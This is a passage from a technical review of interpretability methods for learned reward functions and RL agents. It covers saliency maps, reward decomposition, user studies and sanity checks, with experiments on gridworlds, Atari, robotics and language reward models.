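Michaud and colleagues also argue that goals are often simpler than the means of reaching them. For example, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport in a strange city can predict that they will arrive without knowing which turns the friend will take. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in simplicity to grow as agents become more capable. The argument is plausible for the goals themselves, but a network trained to predict reward may compute it in a roundabout way even when the goal is simple.

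Each reward network was trained by regression to predict a game's true reward for every transition recorded while an expert agent played. This is easier than learning from people, whose judgements are noisy and often biased, so any faults that appear here are more striking. The true reward is also available as a check.

### The missing goal

In CoinFlipGoal, an agent moves around an 11 by 11 grid towards a goal square, which is in the top left or the bottom right with equal probability. The reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the goal, covering it, and 0 otherwise. The reward network takes two greyscale images as input, the state before the move (s) and the state after it (s′).

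The game's code checks whether the agent in s′ covers a goal that was visible in s, so a network that worked the same way would need both images. But the gradient map was far stronger in s′ than in s, which suggested that the network made little use of s. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in s′ and 1 otherwise.

The two rules agree on every transition in CoinFlipGoal, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent covers it. No amount of testing on ordinary play could have told them apart. Michaud and colleagues therefore made inputs by hand that never occur in the game:

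| Handmade input | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | Strongly negative |

The first two results match the guessed rule, but the third doesn't, since the rule would give 0. All three would fit a network that starts from 1 and subtracts something for each goal it detects in s′.

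The gradient map suggested what to test, but it could not have established the rule by itself. It showed only the magnitude of each derivative, so it didn't show that a visible goal lowers the output.

### A wrong reward that trains a good agent

Michaud and colleagues then used an environment called TwoGoals, which has goals in both corners. The network trained on CoinFlipGoal gave about 0 when the agent reached a goal, where the true reward is 1, and slightly negative values elsewhere, where the true reward is 0. Even so, agents trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

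A simplified version shows why. If the network subtracted exactly 1 for each visible goal, its output in TwoGoals would be 0 with the agent on a goal and −1 otherwise, which is the true reward minus 1. The agent should still head for a goal, as it should under the true reward, either to stay there if the episode continues or to avoid further penalties by getting there quickly if the episode ends on arrival. The gap between the network's actual outputs was smaller than 1 but had the same sign.

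The same reward function could fail badly elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would encourage the agent to seek out this object, and the agent's true return would be zero. They did not run this experiment, but the failure follows from the rule they had confirmed. The original network's gradient map would be the same whether someone planned to use the network in TwoGoals or in the environment with this object, so the map can't show which use is safe.

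### The score display

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 when the player scores and 0 otherwise. The only input was s′, represented as the usual four stacked frames. The saliency maps, made with the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, most consistently marked the ball in Breakout and the score display in Seaquest.

Both games show a score, but they update it at different times:

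| | Step on which the player scores | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0, unless the player scores again |
| Score shown in Seaquest | New | New |
| Score shown in Breakout | Old | New |

Since the input contains several frames, the Seaquest network can predict the reward by detecting a change in the score display, without reading the digits or recognising a submarine. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to help, so the network has to use the ball. A reward is likely when the ball is close to the bricks and moving towards them.

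The score itself could help predict future reward in the Q-networks studied by Zahavy and colleagues, but only the change in the score's digits matters for the Seaquest reward network.

To test the maps, Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen and ran the same networks again. The Breakout network still gave 0 and 1 at the right times, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. Breakout works as a control here, because it shows that removing the digits doesn't disrupt every network. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score whenever researchers test reward learning on Atari games, since a network that can see it may not need to learn anything about the game. (Score displays also feature in claims about agents' policies, for example in the game Amidar.)

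### What happened to the agents

Noisier predictions might produce worse agents. Michaud and colleagues trained agents for ten million time steps on either the true reward or the learned reward, with and without the score on the screen. The learned reward came from networks trained with the score visible. All returns below are measured in true reward.

| | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
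|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

In Seaquest, removing the score cut the return under the learned reward by 24%, from 712 to 540. The return under the true reward, which doesn't depend on what the screen shows, fell by 46%, from 1746 to 934. The agent's policy, like the reward network, takes the screen as input, so removing the score may have made the game harder to play. The fall under the learned reward therefore can't be attributed only to the reward network losing its main source of information.

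Once the score was removed, agents trained on the learned reward did better in Seaquest than agents trained on the true reward. In Breakout, where the map predicted no problem, they did slightly worse. The maps correctly predicted which network's output would change, but not which agents would perform worse. The paper reports a single return for each condition without error bars, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A cleaner experiment would hide the score from the reward network and leave it visible to the agent.

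The learned rewards also produced much weaker agents when the score was visible. One possible reason is that the networks had trained only on an expert's games, and a beginner gets into situations that an expert avoids.

### Which changes in reward matter

A saliency map of a reward function treats every change in the output as equally important, but a policy depends on how rewards compare. Suppose an agent can choose one of three final states, with learned rewards of 1.00, 0.99 and 0. The table shows two possible effects of hiding part of the screen, each scored with the squared-change score from the blur method.

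| Effect of hiding the region | New rewards | Score measured at the second state | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies every reward by 10 | 10, 9.9, 0 | 39.7 | First, as before |
| Raises only the second reward | 1.00, 1.01, 0 | 0.0002 | Second |

The first region scores about 200,000 times higher than the second, although no policy would change. Hiding the second changes the best choice, but it would hardly show up on the map.

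The white queen in the chess example caused a similar problem for Q-values, and subtracting the average over the available actions helped. Rewards are harder to correct because the best policy depends on sums of rewards over many steps, so potential shaping can alter every reward without changing the best policy.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that future work could build on EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions that is unaffected by shaping and positive rescaling. One could compute the distance between a reward function with a feature visible and the same function with that feature hidden.

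The paper calls saliency methods "conservative", meaning that the maps highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. But a map can also miss a change that matters, as the second row of the table shows. The paper does warn that its methods could give a false sense of security.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports the reverse of the TwoGoals result. On several robot tasks, networks trained on preferences between behaviours did well on held-out data, but agents trained on those networks performed badly. The networks even scored these agents' behaviour higher than that of agents trained on the true reward. Gradient maps suggested which features the networks had weighted wrongly. In one task, a correct gradient would turn negative as soon as the robot's arm went behind a person's head, so a map showing only magnitudes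 would not have shown the error.

### Simplifying the reward first

Jenner and Gleave's search for a simpler equivalent reward, described earlier, is one response to the problem of irrelevant changes. It could in principle remove the shift in the simplified version of TwoGoals. That shift is a case of shaping as long as the episode continues, because with γ = 0.99, a potential of 100 in every state adds 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 to every reward.

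One version of the method minimises the average size of the rewards, and another minimises the average change from one reward to the next, which favours a smooth curve. The method uses only the reward function's outputs, so it works regardless of how the function was learned.

The learned gridworld rewards that stayed noisy came from either preference comparisons or demonstrations. Simplifying the preference-based rewards tended to make the goal somewhat easier to see. The demonstration-based rewards were further from the true reward, and no potential function could remove the difference.

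They also tested mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, and plotted the reward over time as an expert drove. One reward network learned from preferences based on the true reward, and another from preferences based on a shaped version, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Simplification made both curves easier to read, especially the second, but noise remained.

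Jenner and Gleave argue that this noise reflects real errors in the networks. They tested the method by adding known potentials to the true reward. For two linear potentials, it recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant. With a more complicated potential it only simplified the curve, so some of the remaining noise could come from an imperfect search. If most of the noise comes from the networks, a noisy plot is a useful warning sign that the reward function has learned something other than the intended goal.

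### Comparing two trajectories

A single transition's reward gives little information about behaviour, so another approach is to compare whole sequences of actions. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show the user a short stretch of an agent's behaviour and an alternative that starts from the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car gets +4 for driving straight and +2 for swerving, the user might guess that the reward function penalises swerving.

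A search algorithm chooses the pairs using six criteria, including a large difference in reward and similarity between the two trajectories. Wehner and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld with a burning building, where the agent earns 10 for each person it rescues and 1 for each step it uses a fire extinguisher. They learned a reward function from 1,000 expert demonstrations and generated explanations of it.

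The explanations were tested by training another neural network on 800 of them, rather than by asking people to read them. From 46 hand-picked features of each trajectory, such as the number of people saved, this network predicted the average reward. On new trajectories, the correlation between its predictions and the learned reward function's outputs was at most 0.60. Explanations from the best search algorithm were much more informative than random ones, and a large difference in reward was the most important of the six criteria.

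These results show that the explanations contain usable information, but not that people can use it. A person is unlikely to study 800 examples, and the experiment covered only one reward function in one small environment. Training the same network on single trajectories would have tested whether presenting them in pairs helps.

Comparing trajectories solves part of the shaping problem. The two trajectories start in the same state, so without discounting, shaping affects the comparison only through their end states. But trajectories from the best search algorithm averaged fewer than three steps, so the end states could still have a large effect on the averages.

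### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

The best-supported recent finding comes from robotics. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how one part of the input affected the reward and then the trained robot. It studied Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's work from camera frames and a written instruction. In the main task, the instruction was to open the middle drawer, but Robometer often gave high scores to attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

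In simulation, Luo and colleagues started with a policy that opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They trained copies of it on several reward signals and tested each copy on 512 random starting conditions. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, so scoring the tests didn't require a reward model.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
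|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The 95% intervals are about ±3 to 5 points. The completion signal, which is the control, shows that the rise in wrong-drawer failures comes from the learned reward and isn't a side effect of training.

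Robometer's accuracy and the policy's success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time, but only 53.9% of the time, close to chance, when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The starting rates above imply a figure of about 91% for all other failures, which were far more common and so dominated the overall figure.

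Luo and colleagues explain the effect with a standard result about training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, the new frequency of each outcome is proportional to its old frequency times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose success, wrong-drawer failures and other failures start at 17%, 14% and 69%, with rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, they end at about 30%, 25% and 45%, so both success and wrong-drawer failures become more common.

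Luo and colleagues traced the source of the mistaken reward by re-rendering each attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original position, then giving these frames to Robometer. If an attempt opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new frames showed no newly opened drawer. Like blurring, this perturbs the image, but the resulting scene could really occur. Training on the new scores raised success without clearly increasing wrong-drawer failures, so the movement of the other objects had caused the policy to learn the wrong behavior.

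The effect also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer and failed 8.3% of the time. This rate rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion signal and 10.8% on the re-rendered reward.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a target cube and leave a decoy alone. Before training, Luo and colleagues used the starting policy's scores to predict which of three arrangements would lead training to favour the decoy. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not increase in the other two.

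This goes further than the Atari experiments because it connects part of the input to the reward, and the reward to the behaviour of a trained policy. But it requires a way to re-render the scene, and the researcher must already suspect which objects matter. It would not by itself reveal an unexpected cue, such as background colour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that reward models for robots can depend on this cue. When the colours were swapped in testing, one standard model's accuracy on a pushing task fell to 23.3%.

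### Reward models for text and images

A reward model for language models takes a prompt and a response as input. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced parts of this input for maths problems. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the average percentage of correct picks over four benchmarks.

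| What the reward model saw as the question | Qwen solutions, best of 16 | Llama solutions, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| A question from another problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| (No reward model, one solution) | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly judge whether a solution is consistent and depend little on the question. The Llama results don't fit the second part well. Removing the question erased 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained by using the reward model, and substituting another question erased all of them. The Qwen results could hardly show an effect, because the reward model added only 2.1 points. Solutions often repeat the numbers in the question, so much of its information may remain when the question is removed. As with the capped sum in the first section, an input can matter even if removing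 it has little effect.

*Poolwise* (2026) also found that reward models respond to the match between prompt and response. With the original response, the original prompt scored higher than substitute prompts in 94% to 97% of cases. When a fixed reply replaced the response, the original prompt scored higher than random prompts no more often than chance.

Gradients can assign a reward to individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much replacing one token in a reasoning step with a neutral token would change the step's reward. If e is the token's internal vector and e₀ the neutral token's, the estimate is ∇R · (e − e₀). The method then gives tokens whose estimates are larger in magnitude a larger share of the step's reward or penalty.

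Training a maths model with this method gave an average accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.6% when every token in a step got the same reward and 48.0% when only the final answer counted. The result depended heavily on the choice of neutral token. With an end-of-response token, accuracy fell to 50.3%, no better than giving every token in a step the same reward. The method also worked better with magnitudes than with signs, although the sign should show whether a token helped or hurt. Training on randomly shuffled token weights would help show how much of the gain comes from accurate attribution.

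Explanations in words are easier to read but often fail when tested. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to name features that a reward model prefers, such as polished wording or extra padding. They tested each explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In their best result, the score moved as expected in both tests for only 48% of explanations. On the same reward model, 36% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests.

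In image generation, *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that four reward models trained on human preferences give higher scores to attractive faces. Several of them were built from CLIP, an image-and-text model that didn't show this pattern, which suggests that the preference data introduced it. In *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a program adjusted images to raise their reward-model scores. With two of the models, images of people from diverse groups converged towards images of White people.

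Some language reward models also score unfinished responses, which blurs the distinction between reward and value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the example of answering "What is the capital of Italy?" with "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". The score drops when the extra phrase begins and partly recovers once the phrase turns out to be correct. If the running score is an estimate of the final one, like a state value, the drop could reflect the risk that the rest of the phrase will be wrong, rather than a penalty for those particular words.

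## A strategy game: Q-values split by type of reward, tested on 124 people

When a reward combines several kinds of points, a Q-value combines forecasts of all of them. If an agent swerves in a racing game, its Q-values don't show whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid a crash. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, separate the forecasts. If the reward is a sum of named parts, the expected return is too, so

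Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

where the sum runs over the types of reward and Q_c is the expected return from type c alone. Each part can have its own bar in a chart and its own saliency map.

Suppose a tank can attack a large or a small fort. The numbers here are invented:

| | Large fort | Small fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage dealt | 60 | 25 | +35 |
| Damage taken | −45 | −12 | −33 |
| Total Q | 15 | 13 | +2 |

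Judging by the totals, the agent is almost indifferent. The parts show that it accepts 33 points of extra damage to deal 35 more.

A map of the total can hide the same trade-off. Suppose replacing the large fort with a small one would lower the expected damage dealt and the expected damage taken by 20 points each. The total for attacking it would stay at 15, so the fort would be dark on a map of the total but highlighted on the maps of both parts.

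Each part of the Q-value is still a forecast of future reward, so its saliency map is not a map of the reward function. For example, the "damage taken" bar includes predicted damage many moves from now.

A chart of differences gets crowded when there are many types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues select the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If the differences are +30, +6, +2, −12 and −9, the disadvantages add up to 21, so the +30 is enough by itself. They use a second rule to select the disadvantages that make every selected advantage necessary, which in this example is only the −12.

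### The forecasts depend on the training method

Several training methods move Q_c towards r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′), where r_c is the immediate reward of type c. They differ in the next action, a′, that they assume:

| Method | Assumed next action | What each bar forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The best one for type c alone | The most the agent could get of type c |
| Decomposed SARSA | The one chosen during training, sometimes at random | The return if the random moves continue |
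| Decomposed Q-learning | The one with the highest total | The return under the agent's final policy |

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that decomposed Q-learning converges to the correct parts when a table stores every value, but HRA can go badly wrong. In a small gridworld, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its treasure forecast was about the same for every move, but its gold forecast was higher for moves that didn't end the episode, because the agent could still collect gold afterwards. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so hitting the wall had a higher total forecast. The bars correctly showed why the agent chose the wall, but the agent never collected the gold they forecast.

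The bars also helped with debugging in Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft. Some HRA forecasts for penalties were large and positive, which is impossible because penalties are never above zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to small optimiser errors that training amplified. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of diagnosis to actor-critic agents.

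In the agents that learned to land, shaping rewards for speed and distance to the landing pad accounted for most of the differences in Q-value between actions, while the crash penalty had hardly any influence. Potential-based shaping doesn't change those differences if the forecasts are correct, so either the shaping in this game wasn't potential-based or the forecasts were inaccurate.

### The game and the four groups

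Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on people without AI training. They built a game in which the agent's tank sits between four quadrants and must attack an object in one of them. The agent earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to friends. After destroying something, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health.

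The agent had a separate network for each of six types of reward, such as "enemy fort damaged" and "friendly fort destroyed". The researchers made perturbation maps by changing one object at a time: removing a tank, turning a friend into an enemy, swapping a city for a fort, or changing an object's size or health. The maps showed how much the Q-value changed, but not whether it rose or fell. The researchers also scaled the maps separately for each type of reward and each kind of change, so equally bright regions could stand for very different numbers of points.

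The participants were 124 people recruited at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The researchers assigned them to four groups: no aid, maps only, bars only, or both. Everyone watched the agent make the same 14 decisions. Before each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack. Only then did they see its choice and any aids their group received, so the predictions tested what they had learned from earlier decisions rather than whether they could read the current map.

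At the end, participants described how the agent worked. Four ideas were worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Further insights earned small bonuses, and errors led to small deductions. Two researchers independently scored a fifth of the answers and agreed closely. One of them then scored the rest.

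### Better descriptions, but not better predictions

| Comparison of description scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both aids against no aid | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 |

The published sums of squares imply that the group with both aids scored about 23 points higher than the group with none, a sizeable gap. The evidence is stronger for the bars than for the maps. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed both aids for a significant improvement over no aid, but this doesn't show that adding maps to bars helped. That would require comparing the group with both aids directly to the bars-only group.

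The scoring has two problems. First, the tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which comes close to giving away one of the four ideas. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen bars. Second, the four ideas were what the designers wanted the agent to do, according to *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020). An agent doesn't always do what its designers want. At one decision, a participant with no aid correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, although the agent prefers healthy targets according to the scoring key.

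The researchers also assigned everyone in a session (one to six people) to the same group, but the tests treat every person as independent. This could make the p-values somewhat too small.

The bars were most clearly useful for revealing a flaw. The agent predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side, even for attacks on enemies, although after training it hit friends only when it had no other option. This happened because decomposed SARSA includes the random moves made during training in its predictions. For example, if a random move hits a friend on 5% of turns and loses 100 points each time, the expected loss is 5 points per turn. With γ = 0.9, that adds up to 45 points over all later turns if the game continues. An attack on an enemy could then have a bar of −45 for friendly damage even if the reward function gives no penalty for the attack itself. Only eight participants noticed the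 flaw, and all eight had seen bars. If about half of all participants saw bars, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times.

It is less certain that the maps in particular helped. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, and ten of them had seen maps. A split at least this favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

None of the aids consistently improved predictions, and accuracy did not rise over the 14 decisions. At three decisions, the group with both aids did worst and the group with none did best.

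### What participants misread

The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy, probably because none of the six reward types involves them. Many participants expected it to attack the tanks because they were weak or threatened a friendly city. In one such case, only 19 people predicted correctly, and about two thirds of them had seen bars.

Others took a bright map as the agent's rule for choosing targets. One participant with both aids reasoned that the agent considers its own health first and friend-or-enemy status second, so they predicted an attack on the fourth quadrant. The agent attacked the second quadrant. A map of absolute changes can show that the forecast depends on health, but not whether the agent prefers high or low health. The tutorial may have encouraged such readings by describing the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

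When the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. Everyone in the bars-only group was wrong about one of these decisions. Anderson and colleagues suggest this group needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. The few correct answers from people with both aids fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it.

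People with both aids also took more time. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Their extra time was more than the sum of the extra time for maps alone and for bars alone, but they could also look at up to four times as many maps as the maps-only group. On a standard workload questionnaire, people who saw bars reported more mental effort than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007).

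### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues chose the 14 decisions themselves, and this choice may matter more than the maps. *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) tested the two factors separately with 134 people recruited online. Participants watched short clips of three agents playing Ms Pac-Man. One agent had trained on the ordinary score, one earned points only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

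Half the groups saw random clips. For the other half, a program picked clips with a large gap between the best and second-best Q-values and skipped moments that looked too similar. Within each half, one group also saw saliency maps as green highlights, generated by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that marks fewer regions.

Participants named up to three objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right answers and losing them for wrong ones. They also chose the better player from each of three pairs of agents.

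| | Object score, all three agents | Better player chosen, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| Selected clips | 2.50 | 2.10 |
| Selected clips with maps | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Without maps, selecting the clips improved both scores (p = 0.008 and 0.014). Adding maps did not significantly improve either score. The closest result was for the choice of player with random clips (p = 0.062). For the object score with random clips, the test for improvement gave p = 0.965. The tests appear to be one-sided, and if so, a test for harm would have given about 0.035. Since that is one of several comparisons, it is only a hint that maps of poorly chosen moments can mislead people.

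Maps may have helped people describe strategies in their own words. With selected clips, their descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088). The gain came mainly from people writing that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. Two researchers who had helped train the agents wrote the answer key, and it is hard to know which area a network relies on without a map or a similar method. The gain may therefore show that people can read the maps without showing that the maps are right.

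Most participants didn't mention the maps when explaining their answers. In pilot tests, agents that hadn't yet learned what was important had highlights spread across the screen. Some participants thought these agents were good because they seemed to consider more information. Huber and colleagues also found that their maps hardly changed with the action being explained, so the maps were poorly suited to showing why an agent chose one move over another.

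### Later studies with bars and videos

The researchers then replaced the maps with reward bars. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues asked people which rewards an agent prioritised, with 127 participants for a driving task and 159 for Ms Pac-Man. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both. When people had the bars, selecting which moments to show them made no significant difference overall.

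This test suited the bars unusually well, since they display the quantities that participants had to rank. The agents were trained with HRA, so the bars show the values the agent adds up to choose a move, but those values may be poor predictions of the move's consequences.

Videos can show some of those consequences. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used them to show what would have happened if a driving agent had taken its second-best action and then followed its usual policy for a few steps. In two studies, people ranked the agent's preferences more accurately when they saw the bars and videos together than when they saw either alone.

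The most direct recent test of saliency maps, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), had discouraging results. Towers, Du and colleagues trained four Ms Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of a single moment, and collected 400 answers for each type of explanation.

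| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% |

People were confident or very confident in 188 of the 400 answers they gave using saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were correct, and guessing would give 25%. For every type of explanation, people's ratings of how well they understood it did not correlate with their accuracy.

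SARFA explains an agent's next move, so identifying the agent's goal from its maps is a demanding test. The four agents also trained on different rewards and probably had Q-values on different scales, which affects SARFA scores. But the test is realistic for debugging, where people often want to know what an agent is trying to achieve. Maps did help in the hint-pixel survey, where they highlighted a planted cue, and in the chess puzzles, where they highlighted the pieces behind a single correct move.

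### Showing maps to people

Anyone showing a map should say which number and which action it explains, and whether each marked feature raises or lowers that number. It also helps to choose the moments carefully and use still images, since Huber and colleagues found that people had trouble following highlights in a video. Anderson and colleagues recommend letting people ask for more detail instead of showing everything at once. For questions about goals or trade-offs, labelled bars or videos of outcomes are probably better than maps.

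A user test needs questions with known answers and a group that sees no maps, because people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. It also needs a separate check that the maps accurately reflect the network. In the study by Towers and colleagues, we can't tell from people's answers whether they misread accurate maps or the maps were inaccurate.

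## Four Atari Q-networks: five map methods checked against the network

Researchers have to compare a map with the network itself to find out whether it is accurate. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André did this for five map methods. To their knowledge, no one had done so before with game-playing agents. They trained DQNs on Ms Pac-Man (Pac-Man from here on), Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and made maps of 1,000 states from each game. The agents were very good at Breakout and Space Invaders and bad at the other two.

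All five methods perturb the screen:

- Occlusion paints a small square in one colour, black or grey, and records how far the chosen action's Q-value falls. It repeats this across the whole screen.
- The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues adds up the squared changes over all actions. A DQN has no logits, so the Q-values take their place.
- RISE darkens random parts of the screen many times over. A pixel's score is the average Q-value when that pixel is visible.
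- LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, blacks out random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the Q-value from the visible patches. The model's weights are the scores. The researchers tried three ways of dividing the screen.
- SARFA scores a region mainly by how far the chosen action's softmax share falls without it.

### The sanity check

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for image classifiers, and Huber, Limmer and André applied it to their agents:

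1. Make a map of a state with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and map the same state again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first one.

The three measures of similarity were the rank correlation of the pixel scores, a comparison of small patches, and the correlation between the edges in the two maps. A map with all its signs reversed counted as similar to the original. Pairs of random maps scored below 0.04 on every measure, so a high score indicates resemblance.

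Most of the methods passed. Their maps depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient maps of image classifiers do. The blur method failed because its maps barely changed when the output layer was randomized. This is a serious fault in a map meant to explain an agent's choices, since the output layer determines which action gets the highest Q-value.

The researchers tried two changes to find the cause. Painting the regions black instead of blurring them made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, as occlusion does, made the maps much more dependent on the output layer.

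A thought experiment shows why adding up all the actions causes trouble. Suppose we swapped the output weights for "left" and "right". The agent would now go right wherever it used to go left, but the sum over all actions would be the same, so the blur map would not change at all. Random weights have a similar effect. If blurring a region changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and the output weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the expected blur score for m actions is

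½ m σ² ‖Δh‖²

The map then shows roughly how much each blur disturbs the hidden layer, regardless of how the output layer uses it. Puri and colleagues had already criticised the blur method for including all actions, and this result was the first computational evidence for their criticism. The criticism applies only to the policy map, because the blur method's value map explains a single output.

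LIME also did badly on one measure, the correlation between edges, but this result is probably misleading. All LIME maps of a given state use the same patches, so their edges fall in the same places even when the patches' scores differ.

Passing the sanity check is only weak evidence that a map is accurate. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps made of noise do very well on it, because two random maps hardly resemble each other. The check can also penalise an accurate map. It randomises the top layers first, and if the layers below don't respond to a patch of sky, the layers above can't either, so an accurate map would leave the sky dark both before and after randomisation. In Atari, painting a black patch on a black background has no effect on any network, so some resemblance between the maps is unavoidable.

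Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, the method Rosynski and colleagues preferred for agents, did worse than plain gradients on the sanity check but clearly better when they covered the marked regions of photographs and measured the effect on the classifier. The check's result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a version that used specially designed images. The check is therefore best used to find faults, as it was with the blur method, and not to rank the methods that pass.

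### The insertion metric

The second test measures whether the pixels that a map scores highest have the largest effect on the network's output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced it for photographs. The Atari version works as follows:

1. Cover the whole screen, either with black or with random grey values.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels with the highest scores, about 1.2% of the screen, and record the network's output.
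3. Uncover the next 84 and repeat until the whole screen is visible.
4. Plot the output against the share of the screen uncovered. The area under this curve is the score.

A good map should make the output recover quickly, which gives a large area. In an example with invented numbers, a Pac-Man screen consists of three equal regions, and the Q-value is 0 when all are covered. Uncovering the pellets adds 6, uncovering the score display adds 2, and uncovering a ghost subtracts 4, so the full screen has a Q-value of 4. The score is the area after dividing each Q-value by 4.

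| Order of uncovering | Q-value at each step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pellets, score display, ghost | 0, 6, 8, 4 | 1.33 |
| Pellets, ghost, score display | 0, 6, 2, 4 | 0.83 |
| Ghost, score display, pellets | 0, −4, −2, 4 | −0.33 |

The first order comes from a map that keeps the sign of each effect, and the second from a map that ranks effects by size alone. Both maps could be perfectly accurate, but the first scores higher because it puts the ghost last. Insertion scores are higher when the parts of the image that raise the output come first. This puts the blur method at a disadvantage because it squares its changes and so loses their sign.

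Huber, Limmer and André measured two outputs for each state. The first, their measure of state value, was the Q-value of the action being explained, divided by its value on the original screen. The second was the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average over all actions. They measured both outputs with two ways of covering the screen, so each method got four scores per game.

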